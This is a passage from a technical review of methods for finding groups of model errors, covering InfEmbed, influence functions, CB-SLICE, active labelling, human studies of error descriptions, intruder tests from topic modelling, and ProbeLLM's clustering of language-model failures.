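On dcbench, the benchmark of planted weak groups, InfEmbed had higher precision at 10 than Domino in eight of nine comparisons:

| Data | Rare: Domino | Rare: InfEmbed | Correlation: Domino | Correlation: InfEmbed | Noisy label: Domino | Noisy label: InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | 40% | 65% | 45% | 55% | 60% | 67% |
| Medical images | 39% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 58% | 73% |
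| Brain recordings | 60% | 64% | 55% | 65% | 90% | 81% |

These figures don't show whether InfEmbed beats MCSD. Domino scored 40% on rare groups of everyday images here but 52.5% in the tests by Yu and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues also report that InfEmbed had better coherence scores than Domino in 1,219 of 1,235 settings. But InfEmbed has a built-in advantage, because K-means minimises this score on its embeddings.

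On SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted groups, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but 15% of the groups InfEmbed returned were false discoveries, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot. The InfEmbed team used a reduced version of the benchmark. The figures they report for Spotlight, Domino and Barlow are identical to those Plumb and colleagues published for the full version, so the methods were probably not all tested on the same classifiers.

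In another experiment, a language model sorted 7,600 news articles into four subjects and made 475 errors. One of InfEmbed's groups contains 139 articles, nearly all of them labelled "science and technology" but classified as "business", such as a report on Intel's profits. The model made about 142 errors of this type in total, so sorting the errors by label and answer would have produced almost the same group. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of these articles are mislabelled.

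A more surprising group, from ImageNet, consists mainly of vine snakes and analogue clocks, which an embedding of visible content would be unlikely to put together. All the opponents shown contain a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. This resemblance is a plausible common cause, but the team searched for opponents among test images, as a stand-in for training images. The model never trained on the test images, so they can't themselves have caused the errors.

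The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the cause of the errors was planted. The team added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray of one age class and left the test X-rays unmarked, so a model that relied on the mark would fail on test X-rays of that class. For all three marks, InfEmbed's worst group came from the marked class, and about 80% of the group's top 50 opponents were marked training X-rays. Sorting by label could also have found the group, but it could not have identified the training images responsible for the errors.

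### Approximations

InfEmbed keeps only 100 directions out of possibly millions, and it estimates the curvature from part of the training data. It often leaves out most of the network as well. For the news articles, it used two layers with 590,000 parameters in total.

The influence function is an approximation. Its derivation assumes that the parameters have one best setting and that training has reached it. Modern networks can have many equally good settings. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that the effect of removing an example then has no single value.

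*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small networks, often wrong for ResNet-50 (the network in the X-ray experiment), and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues reply in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) that the estimates may appear fragile because of the procedures used to check them. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) still states that fast methods often give estimates that poorly match the results of retraining.

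Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to its sources. Three differences account for most of it:

- Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while an influence function starts from the trained ones.
- A damping term, which makes the curvature invertible, also keeps the parameters near their current values.
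- Training often stops early, so retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer.

The errors in the calculation itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead give a good estimate of how the current model would change if it no longer had to fit this example but otherwise kept its predictions.

That question suits error analysis quite well, because the evaluator wants to diagnose the existing model, not a new one. It gives less support to the advice to delete the opponents and retrain. *Under the Influence* (2026) also warns that influence functions tend to miss the effects of groups of training examples, and InfEmbed finds opponents by adding up the effects of individual examples. Wang and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would be to remove a group's opponents, retrain, and count how many of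 the group's errors disappear.

Better estimates of influence may help. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and Adam (2025) sample parameter settings near the trained one and measure how the losses on two examples vary together, which avoids inverting the curvature matrix.

### Does similar influence mean a single cause?

InfEmbed would probably put the errors on plastic-wrapped parcels in one group, whether glare or a wrong label caused them. The parcels look much the same, and in every case the label is "damaged" and the model answers "undamaged", so the gradients are nearly equal.

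A single cause can also produce errors with dissimilar influences. If a smeared lens makes the classifier miss some damaged parcels and flag some intact ones as damaged, the two kinds of error have opposing gradients and are likely to end up in different groups.

Influence can also identify only causes that lie in existing training examples. If a model fails on blond men because it saw too few of them, the missing photographs can't appear on a list of influences. Harmful examples, such as photographs of blond women and dark-haired men, may appear, but the evaluator has to infer from them that there were too few blond men. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to find the feature of the opponents that causes the errors.

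### Grouping errors by mistaken concepts

Konforti and colleagues look for the cause of errors inside the model. Their method, CB-SLICE, works on concept bottleneck models, which classify in two stages. For a photograph of a bird, the first stage predicts human-readable concepts such as "medium size" or "lake", and the second uses only those concepts to predict whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird. Any error must therefore arise in one of the two stages.

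CB-SLICE first selects the concepts that matter most for the model's errors. For each misclassified input, it sets each concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how much the final prediction changes. It weights the two results by the predicted probabilities of absence and presence, averages over the errors in each class, and keeps the top ten concepts per class. This weighting favours concepts with uncertain predictions. If the model gives a concept a probability of 60%, the effect of switching it off has a weight of 0.4. At 99% the weight is only 0.01, so CB-SLICE can miss concepts that the model predicts wrongly with high confidence.

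In the second step, CB-SLICE clusters the errors by the predictions for the selected concepts. It fits bell-shaped clouds, as Domino does, and favors groups whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. Finally, it describes each group by the concepts that most affect whether an input belongs to it.

The team tested the method on four datasets with known groups. Besides precision at 10, they report purity, the share of the whole returned group that belongs to the known group. For models that learned both stages together, the results were:

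| Dataset | Precision at 10: CB-SLICE | Precision at 10: best rival | Purity: CB-SLICE | Purity: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83% | 62% | 76% | 25% |
| CelebA | 84% | 64% | 66% | 53% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 91% | 86% | 86% | 72% |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 100% | 50% | 95% | 56% |

Part of this lead comes from the set-up. CB-SLICE clusters only errors, and the known groups are much more common among errors than in the whole dataset. According to the published group sizes and accuracies, the Waterbirds model made about 95 errors. Sorting these by the correct label alone would give an average purity of about 53%, more than twice that of the best rival. CB-SLICE also divided these errors into ten groups, so a typical group has hardly more than the ten members used to calculate precision at 10. Its concepts also include the traits that define the known groups,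 such as the background behind the bird.

The explanations are more impressive than the scores. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits. In one group of errors, it mistakes a 3 on the right for a 2 and answers 5 instead of 6. In another, it recognises both 2s correctly but still answers 5 instead of 4, because pairs of 2s are rare in the training data. The first group could be fixed with more varied 3s in the training data and the second with more pairs of 2s, a difference that closeness scores don't show. In Waterbirds, the model gets about 80% of landbirds over water right, so the background alone doesn't explain its errors on the others. CB-SLICE traces one group of errors to a wrong prediction of "medium size", a trait that mostly belongs to waterbirds.

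Konforti and colleagues choose the number of groups by increasing it until the fit stops improving. They also check how well group membership predicts the true and predicted concepts. On MNIST-Sum, both measures levelled off at five to ten groups, as did precision and purity. They demonstrate the rule only on this dataset, where they used 15 groups for one of the two models.

The main drawback is that the evaluator needs a concept bottleneck model and a good set of labelled concepts. For MetaShift, CLIP supplied the labels, so the method sometimes still relies on a separate network. A concept bottleneck model may also fail in different places from an ordinary network. The ordinary network was 68% accurate on cats outdoors and 76% on dogs indoors, while the jointly trained concept model was 38% and 42% accurate. Someone who trains a concept model only to diagnose an ordinary network may therefore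 find weaknesses that are much milder in the ordinary network.

### Adding a few human labels

An evaluator who already has a pattern in mind can ask people which inputs fit it. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) use a small classifier to choose which inputs to ask about. They train it on a few labelled examples to predict which inputs fit the pattern, have a person label the input it is least certain about, and train it further with that label.

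They tested this on online comments, with existing labels standing in for a person's answers. They compared two representations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. One was the raw embedding from its second-to-last layer. The other came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. For comments labelled "disagree", the best results were:

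| Representation | Classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Raw embedding | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse features | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

With 2% of the available labels, the raw embedding did best, but only with a neural network that needed careful tuning. With the simpler classifier, the sparse features did better and needed fewer labels. The number of labels needed also depended on the type of group. A few hundred were enough to recover comments about women or Christians, which tend to share words, while recovery of the "disagree" and "sad" groups barely improved with fewer than 1,000.

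The accuracies are hard to judge without knowing the size of the group. If a fifth of the comments were in the "disagree" group, a classifier that always output "no" would score 80%. The experiment also tests only whether the program can recover a labelled group, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the language model fails on each group.

### Which embedding suits which question

An evaluator should choose the embedding according to the kind of similarity in question:

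| Question about the errors | Suitable embedding | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Do they look alike or concern the same subject? | A separate network trained on similar data, such as CLIP for everyday photographs | May leave out what the tested model relied on |
| Does the model represent them alike? | The model's own last layer | Groups may have no visible theme |
| Do they depend on the same training examples? | Influence embeddings | Needs gradients and training data, and rests on rough estimates |
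| Do they come from the same mistaken concepts? | Predictions of a concept bottleneck model | Needs such a model and labelled concepts |
| Do the same models fail on them? | Pass/fail results, as in FailureScope | Mixes shared causes with shared difficulty |
| Do they fit a pattern someone already suspects? | Raw embeddings or sparse features, plus human labels | Finds only the suspected pattern |

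Measuring the same group of errors in two embeddings can also be useful. If the errors are close together in an influence embedding but scattered in CLIP, as the vine snakes and clocks probably would be, the evaluator should inspect the training data before searching the images for a common subject.

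## What people see in a group of errors

An evaluator who finds a group of errors usually wants to describe what is wrong with the model, so a person has to look at the group and recognise a pattern. Much of the evidence on whether people can do this comes from researchers who inspected groups found by their own method. This evidence is weak because the researchers know which method produced each group and have a stake in the result. Konforti and colleagues, for instance, relied on their own inspection for every group that matched no known group, and their examples show two images per group.

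### Researchers inspecting their own results

Yu and colleagues tried MCSD on four datasets: CelebA (faces), CheXpert (chest X-rays), BDD100K (driving scenes) and CivilComments (online comments). They searched one category at a time and looked at random samples from each group. In the table, "compactness" means manifold compactness, which can be at most 10.

| Category searched | What the team saw in MCSD's group | Accuracy on the group | Overall accuracy | Compactness | Best rival's compactness |
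|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond | Men | 33.8% | 76.4% | 8.09 | 6.07 (Domino) |
| CelebA, not blond | Women in vintage-style photographs | 75.7% | 98.2% | 5.54 | 3.58 (Domino) |
| CheXpert, ill | Frontal views | 31.5% | 45.5% | 4.70 | 3.66 (PlaneSpot) |
| CheXpert, healthy | Left lateral views | 63.3% | 91.0% | 4.87 | 4.70 (Spotlight) |
| BDD100K, pedestrians | Night scenes | 53.8% | 71.4% | 6.60 | 2.05 (Spotlight) |
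| BDD100K, traffic lights | Night scenes | 57.3% | 69.2% | 4.78 | 2.61 (Spotlight) |
| CivilComments, toxic | Positive attitudes towards minorities | 25.2% | 61.2% | 8.56 | 5.98 (Domino) |
| CivilComments, not toxic | No description given | 60.8% | 90.9% | 7.67 | 7.33 (Spotlight) |

For BDD100K, the percentages are average precision, a score for finding objects that also penalises false alarms.

As expected, MCSD's group is the most compact in every row. The team also found that the images within MCSD's groups of faces and X-rays looked more alike than those within Domino's groups, which score lower, and took this as support for the measure. But the difference they saw depended partly on their judgement. More than half of the faces they sampled from Domino's blond group were men, yet they considered its pattern hard to interpret. Only about 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, so a viewer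 who knew this might have spotted the pattern in Domino's group too.

People can see a pattern in groups that score lower than MCSD's. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that PlaneSpot also found coherent groups of X-rays, although its two groups score only 3.66 and 3.17. A group can also score high without revealing a weakness in the model. Spotlight's group of non-toxic comments is almost as compact as MCSD's, but the model classifies 91.0% of those comments correctly, slightly above its overall accuracy.

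Night scenes are a plausible weakness, since pedestrians and traffic lights are harder to see in the dark. The paper's main figure shows only three scenes per group. If half of all the scenes were taken at night, three scenes picked at random would all be night scenes one time in eight. A larger sample of 18 scenes per group looked much the same, which is less likely to be due to chance. But Yu and colleagues don't report how well the model does on night scenes in general, so the size of the weakness is unclear.

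For the toxic comments, the team gave ChatGPT ten comments from MCSD's group and ten from the whole category, and asked for the main difference. Its answer was that the first ten showed "a critical stance on conservatism and a defense of marginalized groups". The team read the comments and agreed that most were positive about minorities. They suggest that the model misclassifies such comments as harmless even when they insult someone else.

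Not all ten comments fit this description, though. One mocks liberals for having a leader with an IQ below 70, and another quotes the line that the common man is a fool. A language model will also almost always name some difference between two lists when asked. Repeating the question with two random lists would have shown how strong the answer was as evidence.

### How telling is a group of frontal X-rays?

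All the X-rays that Yu and colleagues sampled from the group of ill patients were frontal views. This may not distinguish the group, because most chest X-rays are frontal. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) counts 191,027 frontal and 32,387 lateral (side-on) images in CheXpert's training data, or about 85% frontal. *CheXmask* (2023) gives 187,825 frontal images out of 224,316, or 84%.

Five images drawn at random from the dataset would therefore all be frontal a little under half the time. Twenty images, the size of the longer sample that Yu and colleagues published, would all be frontal 3% or 4% of the time. Five random images would all be lateral less than once in 8,000 draws, so the group of healthy patients is much more striking. Five random blond people from CelebA would all be men less than once in a million draws.

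These figures cover all patients, and the share of frontal views may differ among patients who are ill. According to *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021), CheXpert has lateral images only for some patients, generally those with an uncertain diagnosis.

Such a common trait also can't explain much. The model correctly classifies 45.5% of the images of ill patients. Suppose 85% of these images are frontal. Even if the model got every lateral image right, its accuracy on the frontal ones would still be (45.5 − 15)/0.85, or about 36%, which is at most ten points below its accuracy on all images of ill patients. Accuracy on MCSD's group is only 31.5%, so something besides the view probably makes these images hard. For healthy patients, lateral views are rare enough that the model could do far worse on them and still get 91% right overall.

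Yu and colleagues also tested the views in practice by adding the validation set's frontal images of ill patients and lateral images of healthy patients to the training data and retraining the model. Accuracy on the worst labelled group rose from 40.3% to 70.1%, compared with 50.0% when they added the same number of random images.

This gain may come from the larger share of ill patients in the targeted images rather than from the view. The model's accuracy was 45.5% for ill patients, 91.0% for healthy ones and 86.7% overall, which implies that only about 9% of the images show ill patients. If 85% of the images in both categories are frontal, ill patients make up more than a third of the targeted images but only 9% of the random ones. The model was weakest on ill patients, so about four times as many images of them would probably have helped whatever the view.

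### No independent ratings of compact groups

No study appears to have tested whether people who had no part in designing MCSD find compact groups more coherent. Yu and colleagues asked no one outside their team to rate the groups, and Konforti and colleagues, who cite MCSD, don't report a correlation between compactness and independent human ratings.

The closest work, *Aligned Machine* (2026), compares embedding similarity with human judgements of how similar two items are. Good results on pairs would be encouraging, but they wouldn't validate a score for groups, because a group made up of two unrelated clumps can get the highest possible compactness even if the embedding rates every pair correctly.

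### Asking practitioners

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, did ask outsiders, but about a different method, called Barlow. It takes features from a second network, trained to withstand small changes to its input, because people recognise such features more easily. A small decision tree then splits the images by the strength of a few features to separate errors from successes. For example, one model misclassified 31% of all purses, but 42% of those on which a feature resembling a buckle was weak. The purses in this second group accounted for 64% of the errors.

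The team recruited 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft and showed each of them two such trees. The first was one of five trees whose main features crowd workers had found easy to describe, and the second was chosen at random. All 14 could describe the images in at least one tree, and ten could do so for both. The other four struggled when a feature mixed several concepts, such as sky and wires, or when they couldn't see how its strength related to what the images looked like. They wanted more than five examples.

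Participants also suggested causes and remedies. One thought that a feature the model used for seat belts looked like a hair detector. The most popular remedy was to collect more data.

Barlow makes the red tape mistake less likely, because it calculates the error rate for a branch of the tree from the model's successes there as well as its errors. But the branch consists of images with a weak feature, and the name a person gives that feature may not describe it accurately. Nobody checked whether the model does worse on purses without a visible buckle, or on anything else the practitioners described.

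A larger study by the same team suggests that people can find a feature easy to describe and still disagree about it. The team asked 312 crowd workers to describe 1,200 features, with five people describing nearly every feature. For more than 800 features, the average ratings for ease and confidence were above 3. One of the published "easy" features came from pictures the model had classified as scuba divers. Descriptions of it included "tube or human", "glowing faces", "monkey-like" and "square face".

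The team measured agreement as the average similarity between the workers' descriptions, computed with word embeddings. For the longer descriptions, the five published easy examples and the five published difficult ones both average 0.42. There is no sign here that people agree more on features they find easy, though ten examples are too few to be sure.

### A controlled study

Johnson and colleagues asked people to describe groups of errors, then found more images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. Earlier studies had not tested the descriptions this way.

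They trained a model to recognise objects in the COCO photographs, without planting any weaknesses. They chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, they took the top four groups from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, and drew four sets of random errors for comparison. This gave 60 groups in all.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each described 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which source each group came from. Three participants described each group, and the team collected 180 descriptions in total.

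Before describing the groups for an object, participants saw 40 random photographs of it and the model's overall accuracy. For each group, they then saw the 20 top-ranked photographs, with red borders around the model's errors. They wrote one type of photograph on which they thought the model did worse, marked the photographs that fitted, and rated how hard the group was to describe. The team required a single type because people in an early trial had often combined two, such as giraffes in silhouette and giraffes with a striped animal.

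To check a description, the team had CLIP rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the text. They went through up to 80 of the best matches by hand and kept the first 40 that fit. They dropped descriptions with fewer than 15 fitting photographs, which left 136 descriptions. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on its photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample, the 100 photographs CLIP ranked highest for the object's name alone.

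The comparison sample was necessary because CLIP favours clear, typical pictures. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of CLIP's top 100 photographs but in only 58% of all photographs with broccoli. The team also tried two other checks. The first compared the matching photographs with all photographs of the object. The second did the same, but had CLIP look for photographs that matched the description better than the object's name.

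| Result | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fit the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| Correct descriptions, main check | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Correct descriptions, compared with all photographs of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Correct descriptions, with the second CLIP search | 89% | 67% | 48% |

Groups from both methods had more in common than random errors, and participants found them easier to describe. Only Domino's groups led to significantly more correct descriptions than random errors did. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 in the main check), and it was not significant in the other two checks either. When the team varied the required gap from 10 to 40 points, Domino's lead over random errors was significant every time, while PlaneSpot's was significant only at 30 points.

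The three sources rank in the same order in every check, but the percentages vary widely. Across all sources, 37%, 51% or 68% of the descriptions were correct, depending on the check. The 73% for Domino is therefore useful mainly for comparison with the other figures in its row.

A real weakness is over-represented among a model's errors, which can explain why randomly chosen errors led to a correct description a third of the time. Suppose a trait appears in 20% of the photographs, and the model is wrong on 60% of the photographs with that trait but only 30% of all photographs. The trait then appears in 40% of the errors, or about eight in a random sample of 20. A participant who had just seen 40 ordinary photographs could well notice that the trait was more common among the errors.

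### Matching images and correct descriptions

In the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, visible coherence was a poor sign of a real weakness. Johnson and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of photographs, out of 20, that matched a description and either the size of the performance gap (rank correlation 0.08) or whether the description was correct (0.06). Even when at least 15 photographs matched, only 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of groups from the two methods.

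The correlation was about as low with the other two checks. The study had only about 85 descriptions, so it can rule out a strong correlation but not a weak one, up to roughly 0.27. A correlation that weak would still be of little use to an evaluator who has only one group of errors.

As in the red tape case, all the errors in a group can share a visible pattern even if the model has no weakness on images with that pattern. Suppose a model recognises broccoli in 700 of 1,000 photographs, including 280 of the 400 that show a plate. Its accuracy is 70% both with plates and overall, so the performance gap is zero. A slice discovery method may still return 20 of the 120 errors with plates, and all 20 would fit the description "broccoli on plates".

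Now suppose 100 of the photographs without plates show broccoli on pizza, and the model gets only 40 of these right. A method returns 20 errors, and 12 of them show pizza while the other eight have nothing in common. The pattern is much less tidy, but "broccoli on pizza" is correct, with a performance gap of 30 points.

About eight of 20 errors drawn at random would show a plate. The first group has more because the search chose errors that resemble one another. To avoid being misled, an evaluator can compare how often a trait appears among all the errors and among all the photographs. Plates appear in 40% of both (120 of the 300 errors and 400 of the 1,000 photographs), so the model's error rate on photographs with plates is the same as its overall rate. Pizza appears in 20% of the errors but 10% of the photographs, so the model's error rate on pizza is twice its overall rate.

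Johnson and colleagues think the methods themselves produce such misleading groups, because searching for high error tends to pick the failures from among similar images. They propose showing people counter-evidence, meaning images that fit the description but that the model got right. One participant had asked for a similar way to retrieve other images and check how good the description was.

Some tools start from the description instead. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, which aims to find all the examples that fit a given criterion. The paper recommends using slice discovery to suggest possible weaknesses, then testing them on complete groups like these. *HiBug2* generates visual attributes and then groups the images by them, so every group has a nameable trait from the start. This method works only as well as its attributes, and the number of possible combinations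 grows very quickly as attributes are added.

### Disagreement between viewers

Three people who looked at the same 20 photographs often came away with different ideas about the model. For the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, Johnson and colleagues had two annotators judge which descriptions meant the same thing:

- All three viewers agreed on ten groups (25%). On one of these, they all wrote that the model did worse on broccoli on pizza.
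- Two viewers agreed and one differed on 18 groups (45%).
- All three differed on 12 groups (30%).

These figures are high estimates of agreement, because the team counted two descriptions as the same if either annotator did. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 120 pairs of descriptions, and both saw a match in only 26. If a match had required both annotators, all three viewers could have agreed on at most eight groups.

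The two annotators agreed moderately, so the verdict on whether two people saw the same pattern depends somewhat on who gives it. The annotators gave the same verdict on 98 of 120 pairs, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that *Aligned Machine* uses for human judgements, corrects for chance with the same formula as error consistency. If both annotators labelled about equally many pairs "same", they would agree on 57% by chance, so kappa is about 0.57.

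Viewers can describe the same group differently without contradicting each other. One might write "broccoli on pizza" and another "broccoli with melted cheese", and the model might do badly on both. The annotators had instructions to keep such overlapping descriptions separate unless they covered exactly the same images. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use the disagreement by collecting several descriptions of each group and checking all of them. An evaluator who relies on one viewer gets only one description and can't tell whether another viewer would have written something else.

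### Limits of the study

The study is small, and its 180 descriptions are not independent, because each participant wrote 12 and each group received three. The statistical tests treated the descriptions as independent, so the p-values are probably somewhat too low. This matters little for Domino's lead over random errors (p = 0.0007 in the main check) but more for borderline results, such as Domino's lead over PlaneSpot (p = 0.06).

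All the participants were students, and the photographs showed everyday objects. Radiologists looking at X-rays might recognise patterns that students would miss, or might agree more with one another. Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about doctors and content moderators. The study also tested only one model and two methods, and participants saw no more than 20 photographs from each group.

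The check on each description is approximate too. With only 15 matching photographs, a description with no real performance gap would pass about one time in twenty if the model were 70% accurate. The matching photographs came from the same pool the methods had searched, so they may include some that the participant had already seen. CLIP supplied both the embedding for Domino's groups and the ranking for the check, which could favour Domino. Domino and PlaneSpot had almost the same number of descriptions that met the minimum of 15 photographs, so there is little sign of this bias in those counts.

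Counting matching photographs is also an imperfect measure of visible coherence, because the count depends on how the description is worded. "Giraffes outdoors" would fit nearly any group of giraffe photographs, but the model is unlikely to do much worse on giraffes outdoors than on giraffes in general. Such broad descriptions have many matches and small gaps, and could hide a positive relation between coherence and correctness. An intruder test, in which people pick out the one item from a different group, doesn't depend on wording.

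Johnson and colleagues measured coherence only by which photographs people marked as matching. They didn't calculate any group's manifold compactness or silhouette, so their near-zero correlations apply to visible coherence and not directly to closeness. Scoring the same 60 groups for compactness would take little extra work, and would show whether compact groups have more matching photographs and whether they lead to more correct descriptions.

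## Intruder tests and written descriptions

When people rate how well the members of a group belong together, no rating is right or wrong, so an evaluator can't tell whether a high rating reflects a coherent group or a generous rater. Two kinds of test avoid this problem. In an intruder test, the evaluator hides one outsider among several members of the group and counts how often people find it. In a description test, someone writes a sentence describing the group, and the evaluator checks whether it fits the members and nothing else.

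### The odd word out

The intruder test comes from research on topic models, programs that find themes in a collection of texts and represent each theme by its most probable words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested the long-standing assumption that these themes make sense to people. They took a theme's five most probable words, added a word that was improbable in that theme but common in another, shuffled all six, and asked people to find the added word. Most people quickly pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right.

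Eight paid workers judged each set of words, and the score was the share who chose the planted word. A very low score can also show which of a theme's own words doesn't belong. One theme from the New York Times consisted of committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis, and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" instead of the planted word.

At the time, researchers mostly judged topic models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents. Chang and colleagues compared three types of model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The type that usually predicted best did worst on the intruder test, and across all the models, those that predicted better tended to have less recognisable themes. A dictionary-based measure of how similar a theme's words are in meaning was also a poor guide, with a correlation of only 0.11 with the intruder score.

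### Do automatic coherence scores track people?

Researchers then looked for automatic scores that would agree with people better. The most common one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), is based on how often two words occur close together. Let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities that each word appears in a short stretch of text, and P(a, b) the probability that both do. Then

NPMI = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b).

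The score is 0 if the words appear together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together. If each word appears in 1% of stretches and both appear in 0.5%, the score is 0.74. A theme's score combines the scores for all pairs of its top words.

In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues trace trust in NPMI to a 2014 study by Lau and colleagues, who found that some automatic scores rose with human ratings and intruder results. The agreement was strongest for averages over all of a model's themes, and the evidence for compactness on dcbench also consists of averages. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty later papers on topic models built with neural networks, and none had systematically checked its results with people.

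They ran this check themselves on one older model and two neural ones, with at least fifteen people per theme. One neural model scored far higher than the others on NPMI. People also found intruders most easily in that model's themes, but they gave the older model's themes higher ratings. For individual themes, the rank correlation between the automatic scores and intruder results ranged from 0.17 to 0.45, depending on the score and the texts used to compute it. The team also compared random sets of fifty themes as if each set came from a different model. Even for the best automatic score, about a fifth of the significant differences did not appear in the human judgements.

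The intruder test can also miss coherent themes. One theme contained "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker", and another "condolences", "esteemed" and "board of directors". Both make sense to a reader who knows that the New York Times prints property listings and obituaries, but only 23% of participants found the intruder in either. Participants still gave the obituary theme an average rating of 2.6 out of 3.

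Automatic coherence scores and intruder tests can disagree more on specialist texts. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) applied six types of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and had philosophy students take the intruder test. Top2Vec had the highest automatic coherence and the lowest intruder accuracy, 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest accuracy, 90%. Students did slightly worse when the intruder was close in meaning to the theme's words, but correcting for this didn't change the ranking.

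### From themes to error groups

These correlations don't apply directly to error groups, because NPMI counts words that occur together and manifold compactness counts neighbours in an embedding. NPMI's history is still a warning, because researchers validated it on one kind of model, then used it to select and compare models of another kind, for which it was less reliable. Hoyle and colleagues suspect that neural models can reach a high NPMI without explaining the texts any better, because their word embeddings already encode which words occur together. MCSD maximises compactness directly, so high scores for its groups also need an independent check. An intruder test would be easy to run, since it needs only four errors from the group and one from elsewhere.

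A good result wouldn't guarantee that the errors share a single pattern. In the group of 50 errors, half the photographs have glare and half are upside down. If a sample of four contains two of each, the intruder is the only photograph without a partner, and an attentive viewer will find it. If the sample splits three to one, the viewer has to guess between two odd ones out. Overall, the viewer would find the intruder about 75% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing at random.

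A test by Prouteau and colleagues suits this case better. They show people eight words, either all from one theme or four from each of two, and ask how many themes there are. An evaluator could do the same with eight errors. But the question is harder, and the students agreed less on it than on the intruder test (0.27 versus 0.69, corrected for chance), partly because the team deliberately mixed similar themes.

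The red tape parcels would pass both tests. A parcel without red tape is easy to spot among four that have it, and eight parcels with red tape look like one group. Neither test includes the 180 parcels with red tape that the classifier got right.

### ProbeLLM

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used an intruder test on the failures of language models. Its program, ProbeLLM, starts from existing benchmarks and has a second language model write new questions with checkable answers. Some cover new subjects, and others vary earlier questions to probe a suspected weakness. The program runs 500 rounds of this search on each tested model.

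The team wants clusters to reflect how a model fails and not just what the question is about, so GPT-5.2 compares each wrong answer with the right one and describes the error. An embedding model converts the question and description into a single list of numbers. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then groups failures in dense regions and leaves isolated ones unassigned.

Five annotators, four doctoral students and one undergraduate in computer science, judged the clusters. They saw five failures at a time, four from one cluster and an intruder from another. They found the intruder 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Huang and colleagues don't report how many clusters they tested. The average and its standard deviation of 0.091 would fit a test with as few as six clusters, in which three annotators found every intruder and two missed one each. The annotators also had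 to rate each cluster's coherence from 1 to 5, but the published results don't include these ratings.

The annotators may have picked out intruders by their subject rather than by the type of failure. The starting questions come from five benchmarks, with topics including Python programming, academic subjects and everyday situations. A programming task stands out among four history questions whatever the model got wrong. The team matched intruders by topic difficulty where possible, but annotators could still have relied on the subject. The test would be stricter if the intruder came from the same subject and had a different kind of error.

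Question variants could also have made the clusters look more coherent. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 18% and 73% of search rounds produced variants, for example by replacing a name or another detail. Four versions of one question are easy to recognise as a group. They can show that a failure persists when details change, but they are weaker evidence of a broad weakness than four independent failures.

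A large share of the failures belonged to no cluster:

| Tested model | Failures left unassigned |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-fast | 31.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% |
| Ministral-14B | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.5% |

These shares are lower than those for two earlier probing methods, which left 61% and 77% of Llama-3.1-8B's failures unassigned. But the intruder test covers only failures that HDBSCAN placed in a cluster, and leaving out cases that are hard to cluster makes any clustering look better. It can also raise the silhouette score. If an evaluator put the unassigned failures into random groups and annotators could only guess at the intruders there, accuracy over all failures would be about 70% for Grok-4.1-fast and 56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

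The evidence therefore supports the claim that half to two thirds of the failures have a recognisable structure, but not that failures in general do. Some of the unassigned failures may also follow a pattern, since a weakness that the search found only once or twice can't form a dense region.

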